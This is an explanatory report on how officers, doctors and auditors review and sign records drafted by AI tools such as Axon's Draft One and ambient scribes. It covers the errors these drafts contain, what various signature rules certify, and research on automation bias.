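# Human sign-off on police reports, medical notes and audit papers drafted by AI

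## What is an AI-drafted official record, and how is one made?

An AI-drafted record is an official document that a person signs after an AI system writes the first draft. Examples include police reports about arrests and car crashes, doctors' notes about patients' visits, and auditors' working papers about the tests they ran on a company's accounts. The signature makes the document official. Doctors have dictated to typists for generations, and audit partners sign files that juniors wrote. In those cases, the typist took down what the doctor had said, and the junior had done the work. An AI system instead composes the account from a recording or a set of documents, and the signer first sees it when reading the draft.

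The police product that comes up most often is Draft One, from Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and body cameras. It turns audio from an officer's body-worn camera into a written narrative. The US Justice Department's COPS Office says it is based on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and names one competitor, Truleo's Field Notes. Some tools use facts that the officer types in instead of a recording, and others interview the officer aloud, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. In medicine the usual tool is the ambient scribe, software that records a visit and drafts the clinical note.

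*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts an error in an Australian police test, citing an October report by Australia's ABC News. Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against (a woman's) life". An officer testing the tool on a past case caught the error. According to the officer, the woman says on the body-camera footage that there had been "no threats or anything like that".

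### From recording to filing

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes every step, so we can follow that one sentence through the process and ask where somebody could have stopped it.

The process begins with the recording, and the audio uploads automatically when the officer stops the camera. At this stage, the footage contains the woman's denial and remains the best check on any later text. Officers can make an error less likely while recording by repeating back what people tell them, which Axon advises because the camera picks up its wearer's voice best. If the officer had answered "so, no threats?", the denial would have been on the recording twice.

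Speech-recognition software then turns the audio into a transcript. About five minutes after the recording ends, the officer can ask for a draft. If the software missed the word "no", the error was in the transcript before the draft was written, and only someone who compared the transcript with the audio would have found it.

To produce the draft, the officer picks the recordings to use, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length, from about 200 words to 600–800. The software also shows questions based on the transcript, and the officer can answer them or add notes by voice or keyboard. A typed line such as "she reports no earlier threats" might have prevented the false sentence, or at least given the model a second source that contradicted it. The language model then writes the narrative, by default in the first person, so an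 error reads as something the officer learned at the scene.

The officer previews the draft, then either discards it or inserts it into the report and starts editing. This was the best time to catch the Australian error, because the recording and the transcript sit beside the text. An officer who stopped at the word "threats" could have found that part of the conversation and played it. By default, though, a new user role in Axon's evidence system can read transcripts and generate drafts but cannot view footage unless an administrator allows it. An officer with only those permissions can check the draft against the transcript but not against the recording. If the transcript had lost the "no", the officer would not have found the error this way.

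The officer then signs an attestation, a statement that accompanies the record, by typing their name under text confirming, among other things, that they reviewed it in detail. The software first prompts the officer to read the draft once more, but rereading adds no new information about what the woman said. The officer can check the draft against her words only by going back to the source or remembering the conversation.

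If a department uses Axon's records software, the report then goes to a supervisor for approval. In other departments, the officer copies the text into another records system, and any approval follows the department's rules. A supervisor who was not at the scene would have had little reason to doubt the sentence, because it is plausible and grammatical and fits a call about a hidden gun. To catch the error, the supervisor would have needed to watch the footage or notice a conflict with a colleague's report. After filing, the people best placed to find it are outsiders with a reason to look, such as a defence lawyer who obtains the video.

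### Kinds of error

Transcription software can turn speech into the wrong words. The ACLU (2024), an American civil-liberties organisation, points out that transcription and drafting are separate uses of AI, each prone to mistakes, and that the mistakes can compound. A language model may well turn a garbled line into a clean one, which removes the visible sign of the error. Noise makes transcription less reliable, and the Federation of American Scientists says it is also less reliable for people who speak with an accent or in African-American Vernacular English.

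In a wrong-speaker error, the draft attaches words to the wrong person or event, though the words themselves may be right. In a well-known case from Heber City, Utah, a Disney film was playing in the background during a recording. OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026) records that the resulting draft said an officer had turned into a frog. An officer would notice that error, but might miss a line from a crime drama that fitted the scene. Police radio is a more common source of stray speech, and customer reports that the ACLU cites describe worse results when the recording picks up radio chatter or other conversations.

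Invention means the draft contains something with no basis in the source. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, warned police about an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who swears to that report in court is provably wrong, and defence lawyers can raise the error for years, even if it has no bearing on the case.

Omission is the one type of error that a tool fed only audio cannot avoid. The model works from a transcript, which holds only what somebody said, so it misses a bruise, a smell of alcohol, a nod or a knife on the kitchen table unless someone mentions it. Axon acknowledges this and tells officers to describe what they see aloud or add it afterwards. Draft One also leaves bracketed placeholders where the audio lacked necessary information, but only for gaps the software detects. Some competing products analyse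 video as well, but turning pictures into accurate text is harder than transcribing speech.

The last type of error is inference stated as fact. The Federation of American Scientists describes a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University in which the input for an assault case stated that the victim had not gone to a medical facility, but gave no reason. The AI-written report stated that the victim had refused transport. That is a reasonable guess, but it changes how the victim looks. Covering Companies' *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025) gives a hypothetical example with higher stakes, in which an officer shouts "drop the gun" and the draft reports that the suspect was armed. Narrating aloud is the remedy for omission, but it makes this error easier to make because the officer's interpretation in the moment becomes input to the model.

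The Australian sentence could belong under several of these types. The transcript may have lost a "no", the software may have attributed someone else's words to the woman, or the model may have contradicted an accurate transcript. It is unclear from the published account which of these happened. Someone with the transcript could probably find out quickly, which would help a police force decide what to fix. A prosecutor reading the finished report sees the same sentence whatever the cause.

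### Review, editing and automation bias

Reviewing a draft means reading it against what happened or against the source material, while editing means changing its text. An officer can do either without the other, though people often treat "the officer edited the draft" as if it meant "the officer checked the draft". An officer who watches the footage, finds the draft accurate and changes nothing has reviewed it without editing it. If the officer instead fixes the spelling of a street and swaps two paragraphs, the draft has been edited, but the officer may never have asked whether the woman it describes really reported threats. Draft One can measure how much of the text an officer changed, and it counts words that merely moved as changed.

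The check also depends on what the signer compares the draft with. Memory is the quickest source, but it is incomplete. Users told the COPS Office that the software captures speech the officer did not notice or does not remember. This is supposed to be the tools' main strength, but the officer can check those passages only against the recording. Reading a fluent account may also change what the officer remembers. Some critics therefore object to drafting from recordings, since the officer sees the AI's version before writing down a personal recollection.

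Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors and omissions. It need not involve laziness. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told the trade journal Medical Economics (*Take note*, 2026) that after 49 perfect notes, no human gives full attention to the fiftieth. A good tool can make this worse, because each correct draft makes checking seem like wasted effort. Omissions are especially hard to spot because nothing on the page prompts doubt, so the reader has to recall what is missing.

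### Medical notes and audit working papers

A clinical note is made in nearly the same way. The scribe records the visit, and the software drafts a note under standard headings, such as the patient's main complaint, history, assessment and plan. The clinician edits and signs the note, and it goes into the patient's record. This draft is also limited to what the audio captured, so it will leave out a swollen joint that the doctor felt but did not mention.

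The difference is how much the software selects. An AI scribe drops the small talk and groups related details, so that chest pain from the start of a visit appears next to breathlessness that the patient mentioned five minutes later. Wachter regards this sorting as the real advance over older dictation software. But it also requires the scribe to leave things out, and some of what it omits will have mattered. Many scribes also suggest billing codes, so an error can become a false charge. Usually no one in the role of a police supervisor reviews a qualified doctor's routine note, so the doctor who signs it is the last check.

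An audit working paper records what the auditor examined in a test, what they found and what they concluded. The source is mostly documents, such as ledgers, contracts and invoices, so the software rarely mishears words or attributes them to the wrong speaker, except when it summarises a recorded interview. It can still invent, omit or infer details. Normally, both the person who prepared the paper and a more senior reviewer sign it. Much of the paper describes the auditor's own work, which is only partly true of the other two records. Software can't tell from invoices alone whether anyone compared them with the delivery notes, so a draft stating that someone did would be an inference about the signer's own conduct.

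### Who relies on the records

Prosecutors use police reports to decide on charges and negotiate pleas. Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so, as Fradella and White stress, the report is often the main account on which a case is decided. A witness may never testify to correct it. Reports also inform decisions on probable cause and pretrial detention, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, which draws on a law review article by Andrew Ferguson. A sentence about earlier threats to a woman's life could weigh heavily in either decision. Officers reread their reports before testifying months later, insurers use them to assess liability, and investigators consult them when someone accuses an officer of misconduct.

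The next clinician relies on a medical note to learn what the patient reported and what the last doctor ruled out, and often has no other account of the visit. Insurers also pay claims based on the note. Investors read the auditor's opinion on the accounts and rarely see the audit working papers, but the opinion is only as reliable as those papers.

### How widely people use the tools

AI scribes have spread fastest, at least in large, well-funded health systems. Medical Economics reports that 70% of UCSF's physicians were using them in daily practice as of 2026. At Kaiser Permanente, 7,260 physicians used them in more than 2.5 million patient encounters over the 14 months to December 2024. Mass General Brigham began a pilot with 18 physicians in July 2023, and by spring 2025 more than 3,000 had access. A three-provider practice in rural Wisconsin decided to wait after seeing a price of about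 $500 per provider per month.

Police figures are looser. In December 2026 Fradella and White put Draft One in hundreds of US departments. The country has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, so that is somewhere between 1% and 6% of them, though the share of officers could be quite different, since about three-quarters of agencies have fewer than 25. Larger numbers in circulation mostly measure something else:

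- In Axon's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company's president said that nearly all large US agencies now include AI in their purchases. That covers every AI product Axon sells.
- Axon's *2025 Annual Report* counts more than 500 agencies live on Axon Assistant, a body-camera assistant that also translates and answers questions about policy.
- The National Policing Institute (2026) found that 83% of the agencies at its April roundtable had deployed at least one AI tool of some kind, and that 44% had given nobody any AI-specific training. Agencies that attend a roundtable on AI are hardly a random sample.

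Local reporting fits the lower estimate. Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, found a "small but growing number" of Michigan departments using AI for reports in September. In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves, and the software wrote the rest.

Departments also differ in which cases they let AI write up. Fortune (2024) reported that Oklahoma City used Draft One only for minor incidents without an arrest, after prosecutors advised caution, while the police chief in Lafayette, Indiana, let every officer use it. By 2026, Draft One's default settings excluded felonies and arrests, but any department could change them to include those cases.

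Police tools are at an earlier stage outside the United States. By April 2026, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had been piloting Draft One for more than six months, according to National Post's *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio* (2026). Australian law enforcement agencies have spent $400 million on Axon's Tasers, cameras and cloud storage, and in *AI and the police. Axon's phantom officers and a vanishing audit trail*, Sainsbury (2026) expected AI-written reports to come next.

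## What does the signature certify?

When officers wrote their own reports, nobody had much reason to ask what the signature at the bottom meant. The person who signed had also chosen the words and had mostly drawn them from memory. With an AI draft, an officer can sign a sentence without having written it and without remembering what it describes. Whether that makes the signature misleading depends on what it asserts, and there are at least five candidates:

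- Identity: a particular person signed.
- Authorship: the signer wrote the text.
- Review: the signer checked the text before signing.
- Truth: the text is true to the signer's own knowledge.
- Responsibility: the signer will answer for the text.

These labels aren't legal terms, but they make it possible to compare rules that lawmakers, agencies and companies wrote for very different documents.

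### Draft One's acknowledgement

The default attestation that officers sign in Axon's software begins by acknowledging that the report "was generated using Draft One by Axon". This concerns authorship but doesn't show how much the officer wrote. An officer who largely rewrote the draft would sign the same words as one who only corrected a street name.

The officer then confirms having "reviewed the report in detail". The clause doesn't mention the recording or the transcript, so an officer who reads every line but plays no footage can sign it honestly. The officer also confirms having "made any necessary edits". An officer who made no edits can truthfully sign this if none seemed necessary, but an officer who noticed that the draft left out a bruise and didn't add it cannot.

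In the next clause, the officer states a belief that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". This is a claim about the officer's memory, although most readers would expect one about the events themselves. An officer who misremembers the colour of a car and signs a draft with the same mistake has made a true statement. On a strict reading, the statement is false if the report includes something the officer doesn't remember, even if it is accurate. That fits badly with Draft One, whose selling point is that it picks up speech the officer missed or forgot. Adding such speech reduces the share of the report that the officer can honestly call recollection.

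The statement ends, "If needed, I am willing to testify to the accuracy of this report." This shifts the subject from the accuracy of a memory to the accuracy of the report. The signer promises to defend the text in court, which is close to accepting responsibility, but does not agree to take the blame if it is wrong. The audit log nevertheless records the event as signing a "liability disclosure", though the statement never uses the word "liability".

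Any agency can replace Axon's standard statement with its own, so two officers in neighbouring towns may certify different things with the same software. A lawyer who wants to know what an officer certified would have to check the audit log, which keeps the full wording that each officer signed. The report itself could mislead readers. Agencies can print an acknowledgement at the foot of each draft, but the default footer always uses Axon's standard wording, even when the officer has signed a custom statement.

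What the signature covers also depends on when the officer signs. In departments that paste the narrative into another company's records system, the officer signs when copying the text, so the signature doesn't cover changes made after pasting. Officers can also copy up to half of a draft, in passages of 250 characters, before they have to sign.

### California's verification

California's SB 524, now Penal Code section 13663, requires a different statement. Since January 1, 2026, police agencies must disclose the use of AI, keep the first draft, and have a policy requiring officers to sign any report that AI wrote in whole or part. By signing, the officer verifies that they "reviewed the contents of that report" and that the facts in it "are true and correct".

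California's required verification is weaker than Axon's default in one respect, since it doesn't require review "in detail" or any willingness to testify. It is much stronger on truth, because the officer vouches for the facts without saying "I believe" or mentioning recollection. An officer can verify a forgotten remark by playing the footage, but if they rely on a vivid memory that is mistaken, they have verified something false. A California agency that used Axon's default text as its only attestation would arguably fall short, because a belief about one's memory is not a verification of the facts.

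The word "facts" is somewhat ambiguous. Police reports are full of what other people said, and an officer can't verify that a witness told the truth. The sensible reading is that the officer verifies that the witness said it. The officer would then be responsible for verifying the false sentence from the Australian test, about a woman reporting earlier threats, because the error concerned what she had said.

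The statute is worded carefully on authorship. It describes the signer as the person who "prepared" the report and defines the first draft as the work of AI alone. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a newsletter for its staff, summarises this as a requirement for "the author's signature". People ordinarily talk about signed reports this way, but the statute doesn't call the signer the author.

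Signing also changes the legal status of the text. Only the signed final version counts as the official report, and an AI-written draft does not count as the officer's statement. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025), the Assembly added the provision on drafts by amendment. The provision probably protects officers, since a defence lawyer might otherwise treat a sentence the officer deleted from the draft as the officer's earlier statement.

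### Hospital notes and Medicare claims

American hospitals must meet federal conditions to take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. One of these, 42 CFR 482.24 (*Condition of participation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers medical records. It requires every entry to be "legible, complete, dated, timed, and authenticated" by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service. That person must therefore authenticate the entry even if someone or something else typed it. The regulation also requires a system of "author identification", but it doesn't define authentication.

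The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explains authentication in its guidance for hospital inspectors, *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009). Each author must take a specific action to verify that the entry is accurate and that it is "his/her entry or that he/she is responsible for the entry". A doctor can therefore authenticate a note from an ambient scribe by taking responsibility for it, without claiming to have written it.

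The guidance addresses review less directly. A hospital breaks the rule if doctors authenticate entries they cannot yet see, for instance because nobody has transcribed them, or if it treats a doctor's silence after a deadline as approval. An ambient scribe therefore has to produce the note before the doctor signs. A doctor who opens the finished note and signs it two seconds later still satisfies this part of the guidance, because the doctor had the chance to review the note and the hospital can show that the signature came after the text. The guidance is old but seems to stand, since CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) lists changes to other passages on medical records but not to this one.

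Medicare applies separate signature rules when its contractors check whether a claim should be paid. CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation", but doesn't specify which of these different things a given signature expresses. The manual is more specific about notes written by a scribe. The doctor signs to affirm that the note "adequately documents the care provided", and the scribe doesn't have to sign. For electronic signatures, the named individual and the provider are both responsible for the authenticity of the information.

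If a required signature is missing, the doctor can often send an attestation afterwards. CMS offers sample wording that states much more than an ordinary signature does. The doctor attests that the entry accurately reflects "signatures/notations that I made" while treating the patient, that the information is "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge", and that falsifying it may bring criminal liability. A doctor whose note came from an ambient scribe should hesitate over the first statement, because the software made the notations. CMS doesn't require this wording, so the doctor could write a more accurate attestation.

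How much checking Medicare expects depends on who drafted the note. According to CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), a doctor who relies on a medical student's note must "review and verify" it, while a doctor who uses a scribe only has to sign the note and needn't record who transcribed it. CMS updated this fact sheet in July 2025 to cover AI. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, reports in *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* (2025) that a clinician must sign to authenticate records transcribed by another party, including AI or dictation software.

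That treats AI like a scribe. This makes sense for dictation software, because the doctor chooses the words. But an ambient AI scribe selects what to include and composes the text, which is closer to what a medical student does when writing up a visit. The student rule, which expressly requires review, looks like the better fit for these tools.

### Making the signer state the meaning

21 CFR 11.50, *Signature manifestations*, covers electronic records kept under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, such as those from drug manufacturing. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and "the meaning (such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship) associated with the signature". Printouts and screen displays must also include all of this, so a reader doesn't need the audit log to find it.

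The eCFR's *General requirements* require each electronic signature to be unique to one person and the organisation to verify that person's identity before issuing it.

The FDA rule doesn't cover police reports or ordinary clinical notes, but it would suit them. An officer could sign for review and responsibility but not authorship. The rule's examples of what a signature can mean don't include truth, though the words "such as" allow for it.

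Labeling a signature "reviewed" doesn't always make clear what the signer checked. In a question published by the trade magazine BioPharm International, a company said an auditor had found fault with its signatures. Its documents often had the names and titles of as many as ten reviewers, but nothing described what each was supposed to review. The same could happen with an AI-drafted record. "Reviewed" under a police narrative might mean that the officer compared it with the video, compared it with memory or corrected the grammar.

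### Sworn statements and court filings

Some signatures have the legal force of an oath. Under 28 U.S.C. 1746, *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury* (1976), an unsworn written declaration can replace a sworn one in most federal matters. The signer declares "under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct", then dates and signs it, without needing a notary.

With the required words, the signer of a declaration affirms that its contents are true and accepts responsibility for them under penalty of perjury. The words don't mention whether the signer reviewed the text or how the signer knows it is true. They also don't mention who wrote it, so a person can sign a declaration that a lawyer drafted. California's legislators chose the same phrase, "true and correct", for police reports but left out the penalty of perjury.

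Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper in a federal civil case certifies, among other things, that its factual claims have evidentiary support or are likely to have it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", formed after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", as Finnegan, a law firm, quotes the rule. The rule can't sensibly require lawyers to vouch from memory, because they usually weren't present at the events they describe. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (Robertson, 2026), guidelines from a federal magistrate judge in Oklahoma, stresses that the rule covers all filings, including those of people without a lawyer.

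Under the 1937 version of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, a lawyer's signature certified "that he has read the pleading" and that there was "good ground to support it", as quoted in the New York City Bar Association's *Report on the 1993 Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11* (2023). A later version, quoted in a Supreme Court copyright case on Justia, still had the signer certify having read the paper and added a reasonable inquiry. The current text keeps the inquiry but no longer expressly mentions reading. It is hard to see how a lawyer could make a reasonable inquiry into a paper without reading it, so the duty has probably grown.

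Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the signature means, even though a rule has covered it since 1937 and courts can sanction them for breaking it. A police officer signing a report by typing a name into a box at the end of a shift is unlikely to give it more thought.

Still, a duty of inquiry suits AI drafts better than Axon's standard of recollection. An officer who doesn't remember a remark would have to check the recording, which can show whether it was made.

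### The rules compared

The table gives the result for each rule. "Not stated" means the signer makes no such claim in the required words, though a court might still infer one.

| Rule | Identity | Authorship | Review | Truth to own knowledge | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft One's default acknowledgement | Yes, by typed name | Only that the officer used Draft One | Yes, "in detail" | Only a belief that the report matches the officer's recollection | Partly: willing to testify |
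| SB 524 verification | Yes | No: the signer "prepared" the report | Yes | Facts "true and correct"; basis not stated | Not stated, but the report becomes the officer's statement |
| 42 CFR 482.24, with CMS guidance | Yes | Either authorship or responsibility | Must be possible before signing | Entry is accurate; basis not stated | Either authorship or responsibility |
| Medicare signature on a scribe's note | Yes | No | Not stated | Note "adequately documents" the care | Yes, expressly for electronic signatures |
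| 21 CFR 11.50 | Yes | If the signer states it | If the signer states it | Not among the examples | If the signer states it |
| 28 U.S.C. 1746 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | "True and correct"; basis not stated | Yes, under penalty of perjury |
| Rule 11 | Yes | Not stated | Reasonable inquiry | Evidentiary support, to the best of the signer's knowledge, information and belief | Yes, through sanctions |

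The signer's identity is the only thing a signature certifies under every rule in the table. No rule requires every signer to claim authorship, so an officer or doctor who signs text drafted by AI isn't lying about who wrote it just by signing. The rules differ most on what the signer asserts about the text's truth, and only Axon's default ties that assertion to the signer's memory.

### A true sentence that the officer doesn't remember

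Suppose a neighbour tells an officer that a white van arrived at about ten. The officer is watching a doorway and doesn't take in the remark, but the body camera records it. The AI draft contains the sentence "The neighbour told me that a white van arrived at about 10 p.m." The officer reads the draft carefully that evening, finds nothing odd in it, and signs Axon's default acknowledgement without opening the footage.

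Identity is true, and authorship is false. The officer didn't write the sentence, although the acknowledgement doesn't claim otherwise.

The officer's claim to have reviewed the report is true only in a limited sense. The officer read the sentence, which most people would accept as having "reviewed the report in detail". But the officer did not remember what it described and did not open the footage, so had nothing to compare it with. Reading the sentence could have revealed a misspelt name or an absurdity, but not a wrong time.

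The sentence is true, but the officer doesn't know that it is. If the neighbour had said eleven and the software had misheard, the officer would still have signed. On a strict reading, the acknowledgement is false, because the officer has no recollection for the sentence to represent. The clause could also be read more loosely as covering the report as a whole, in which case one forgotten remark doesn't make it false. California's verification, by contrast, is true because the fact is correct, though the officer was right only by luck.

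When an officer signs a report, the claim to take responsibility for it is true because signing creates that responsibility. The officer can take responsibility for a sentence without knowing whether it is right, as people do when they sign a contract they haven't read.

Now suppose the officer plays the clip before signing and hears the neighbour say "ten". The claim to have reviewed the report is then fully true, and the officer has good grounds for verifying the fact under the California wording. But the officer may still not remember the conversation, or may be unable to tell a returning memory from the effect of having just watched the clip. The officer could solve this by changing the sentence to "On my body-camera footage, the neighbour says that a white van arrived at about 10 p.m." The officer can vouch for that wording and explain it in court, and it shows the reader where the information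 came from, which the draft's "told me" does not.

### Does it matter who wrote the words?

One view is that authorship is irrelevant if the signer vouches for the text. Most of the rules above fit this view. Doctors sign notes written by scribes and witnesses sign declarations drafted by lawyers, and readers still hold the signer responsible for the contents. On this view, a police report is a set of claims about an event. If the claims are right and a named officer vouches for them, it doesn't matter whether the officer or a language model wrote the sentences.

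The main police officers' association in California came close to this position when it opposed SB 524. According to *SB 524* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier text of the bill, the association objected that a notice about AI on every page would stigmatise officers' work, and that defence lawyers could use the notice to cast doubt on an account however carefully the officer had checked and edited it.

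The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, replied in effect that an officer's vouching for a report isn't enough. It said prosecutors rely almost entirely on police reports when filing cases and do no investigation of their own, so they and the courts need to know when AI helped write a report. The association also supported the signed verification, so that readers would have the officer's word as well as a reason to test it.

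In an example from the committee's analysis, a healthcare worker told a May 2025 hearing about an HIV-positive patient who had mentioned pine needles in the yard. The AI system's note described the patient as an intravenous drug user. A clinician who signed that note would have vouched for it, and the next clinician could not have told from the signature that the claim came from a remark about pine needles.

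A deeper objection would apply even if the software never made a mistake. A report that an officer writes unaided is evidence of what the officer noticed and remembered, as well as of what happened, so its omissions are informative. If the officer wrote nothing about a van, perhaps the van played no part in the decision to search a garage. When software drafts the report from the recording, the van appears whether or not the officer noticed it. The report and the video also can no longer corroborate each other, because the report is made from the video's soundtrack.

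Which view is right depends on what the reader wants from the record. If the reader wants to know when a van arrived, an AI-drafted sentence that the officer checked and signed is as good as one the officer composed. It may well be better, since people often misremember times and exact words. If the reader wants to know why the officer thought a search was justified, the objection seems right. By signing, the officer can adopt a machine's sentence about suspicion, but the signature doesn't show that the officer had that suspicion at the time. Similarly, the patient's history in a medical note can come from a recording, but the assessment is supposed to be the doctor's own reasoning.

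Even for plain facts, the view that a signature vouches for the text holds only if signers check what they sign. Someone who signs without reading can still be blamed for errors, but the signature gives the reader no more reason to believe the text.

An officer could preserve some evidence of what they remembered by writing a few lines before seeing the draft. Draft One's box for added notes would be the natural place, but Axon's system records only that an officer entered something there, not the text itself. California's requirement to keep the first draft covers the AI's text but not the officer's notes.

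## How well do people catch errors in a machine's draft?

To measure how often signers notice errors in a draft, researchers need to know where the errors are, and even experts can disagree about that in real records. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial ambient scribes and found a verified failure in 28% to 97% of the sampled notes, depending on the standard they applied. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors themselves and checking which ones remain after review.

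### Experiments with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed them. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Each flawed draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, so one difficult message can't explain the result. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

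This was a simulation, and doctors might read more carefully when a mistake could hurt someone. All the doctors also worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) compared reports started from a simulated AI draft with reports started from the usual template, which describes a normal chest. One radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. In half the cases, the researchers planted one to three errors in the draft. An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 with templates, a difference that could easily be chance. The median time per report was 435 seconds with drafts and 573 seconds with templates.

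Those averages come to about eight significant errors across the 30 reports that began as AI drafts. Roughly 15 of those drafts had at least one planted error, and many had more, so the readers probably removed a good share of them. However, some planted errors may have been too minor to count as significant. Three readers are also too few to rule out a real increase in errors. Four of the researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company that one of them co-founded.

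The readers in this experiment had the scan open beside the draft, and examining the scan was their job. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft. The nearest equivalent in police work is an officer who watches the footage while editing, rather than one who reads the draft through at the end of a shift.

People also do well when finding errors is the whole task. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports containing planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%. The reports weren't AI drafts, and some of the errors, such as spelling mistakes, can be spotted without seeing the scan. But the gap between these results and those of the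 message experiment suggests that doctors often miss errors because they aren't looking for them. This fits the Australian police test, in which the officer who caught the false sentence about threats was testing the software.

### What older research found

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medical software. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

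| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A mammogram rating is a single answer that the radiologist accepts or replaces, but someone signing a draft may have to find one wrong sentence among many correct ones. The newer experiments test that search and let people edit the text, so they are a better guide to signed records. They also show that the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. A radiologist who accepts a wrong rating four times out of five might do much better with a draft report and time to compare it with the scan.

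### Why readers miss errors

Reviewers may miss errors because their attention falls when errors are rare. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of almost 13,000 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, which found a 1.47% rate of invented content and a 3.45% rate of omissions. A doctor would therefore read about 68 sentences for each one with invented content.

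Errors are much more common per note than per sentence. Even by the lowest figure from Fox and colleagues, more than a quarter of notes had a verified failure, so a run of 49 perfect notes, as in Robert Wachter's example, would be extremely unlikely. A doctor who remembers such a run probably missed errors in some of the notes. Each missed error adds to the doctor's trust in the tool.

None of the experiments above compared the same readers at high and low error rates, so the effect of rarity on people checking AI drafts is an inference from other monitoring tasks. If the effect also applies to AI drafts, the experiments may overstate how well signers catch errors. More than a fifth of the drafts in the message experiment were wrong, and a doctor who spots one bad draft early has a reason to read the rest more carefully.

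Fluent writing may also make errors harder to catch, because people may take a smooth, confident sentence as a sign that somebody checked the facts. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A direct test would give readers the same error in polished and clumsy prose and compare how often they caught it.

A draft can also anchor readers' judgement, so that they start from its version and adjust too little. The mammogram results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the radiologists simply deferred to a system they thought was better than they were. Researchers could separate the two by asking some people to write their own account before seeing the draft and others to start from the draft.

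In a Yale study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026), 47 medical students wrote a note about a practice patient, then revised it after seeing a note from an ambient scribe. The quality of their notes barely changed, and Talwalkar suggests that writing first may have protected their judgement. But every student wrote first, so the study can't show that the order made the difference.

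When a draft leaves something out, the reader has no text to question, and the Yale students' notes offer a small example. In the section on the main complaint, the scribe's notes usually left out how long the patient had been having symptoms. After students saw those notes, the number whose own version of the section was fully acceptable fell from 21 to 16. Some students may have cut a detail they had originally got right. The drop was only borderline significant, and the study compared ten parts of the note, so it could be due to chance.

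Omissions may be hard to find even for AI systems, which don't get tired. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. The experiment had no human reviewers, but people probably have the same problem.

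How much this matters depends on what share of a tool's errors are omissions, and published audits of AI notes report very different figures. Fox and colleagues found 23.1%, while other audits found 54–86%. They show that different counting methods could produce a gap that large.

### How a draft can change the reader's memory

An officer who notices that a draft conflicts with their memory can check the recording. But reading the draft may change that memory so that the officer doesn't notice a conflict.

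In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno showed participants an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian. Participants came back one or two days later to read an AI-generated summary. For some of them, the researchers had edited the summary to replace a stop sign with a yield sign, or the reverse. Participants then chose which sign they had seen. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that, among 328 people, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

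Guessing between the two signs would have given 50% correct answers, so the misleading summary must have led some people to choose the wrong sign, beyond just making them unsure. They still remembered the video in general, since 96.6% correctly recalled whether the scene took place by day or night.

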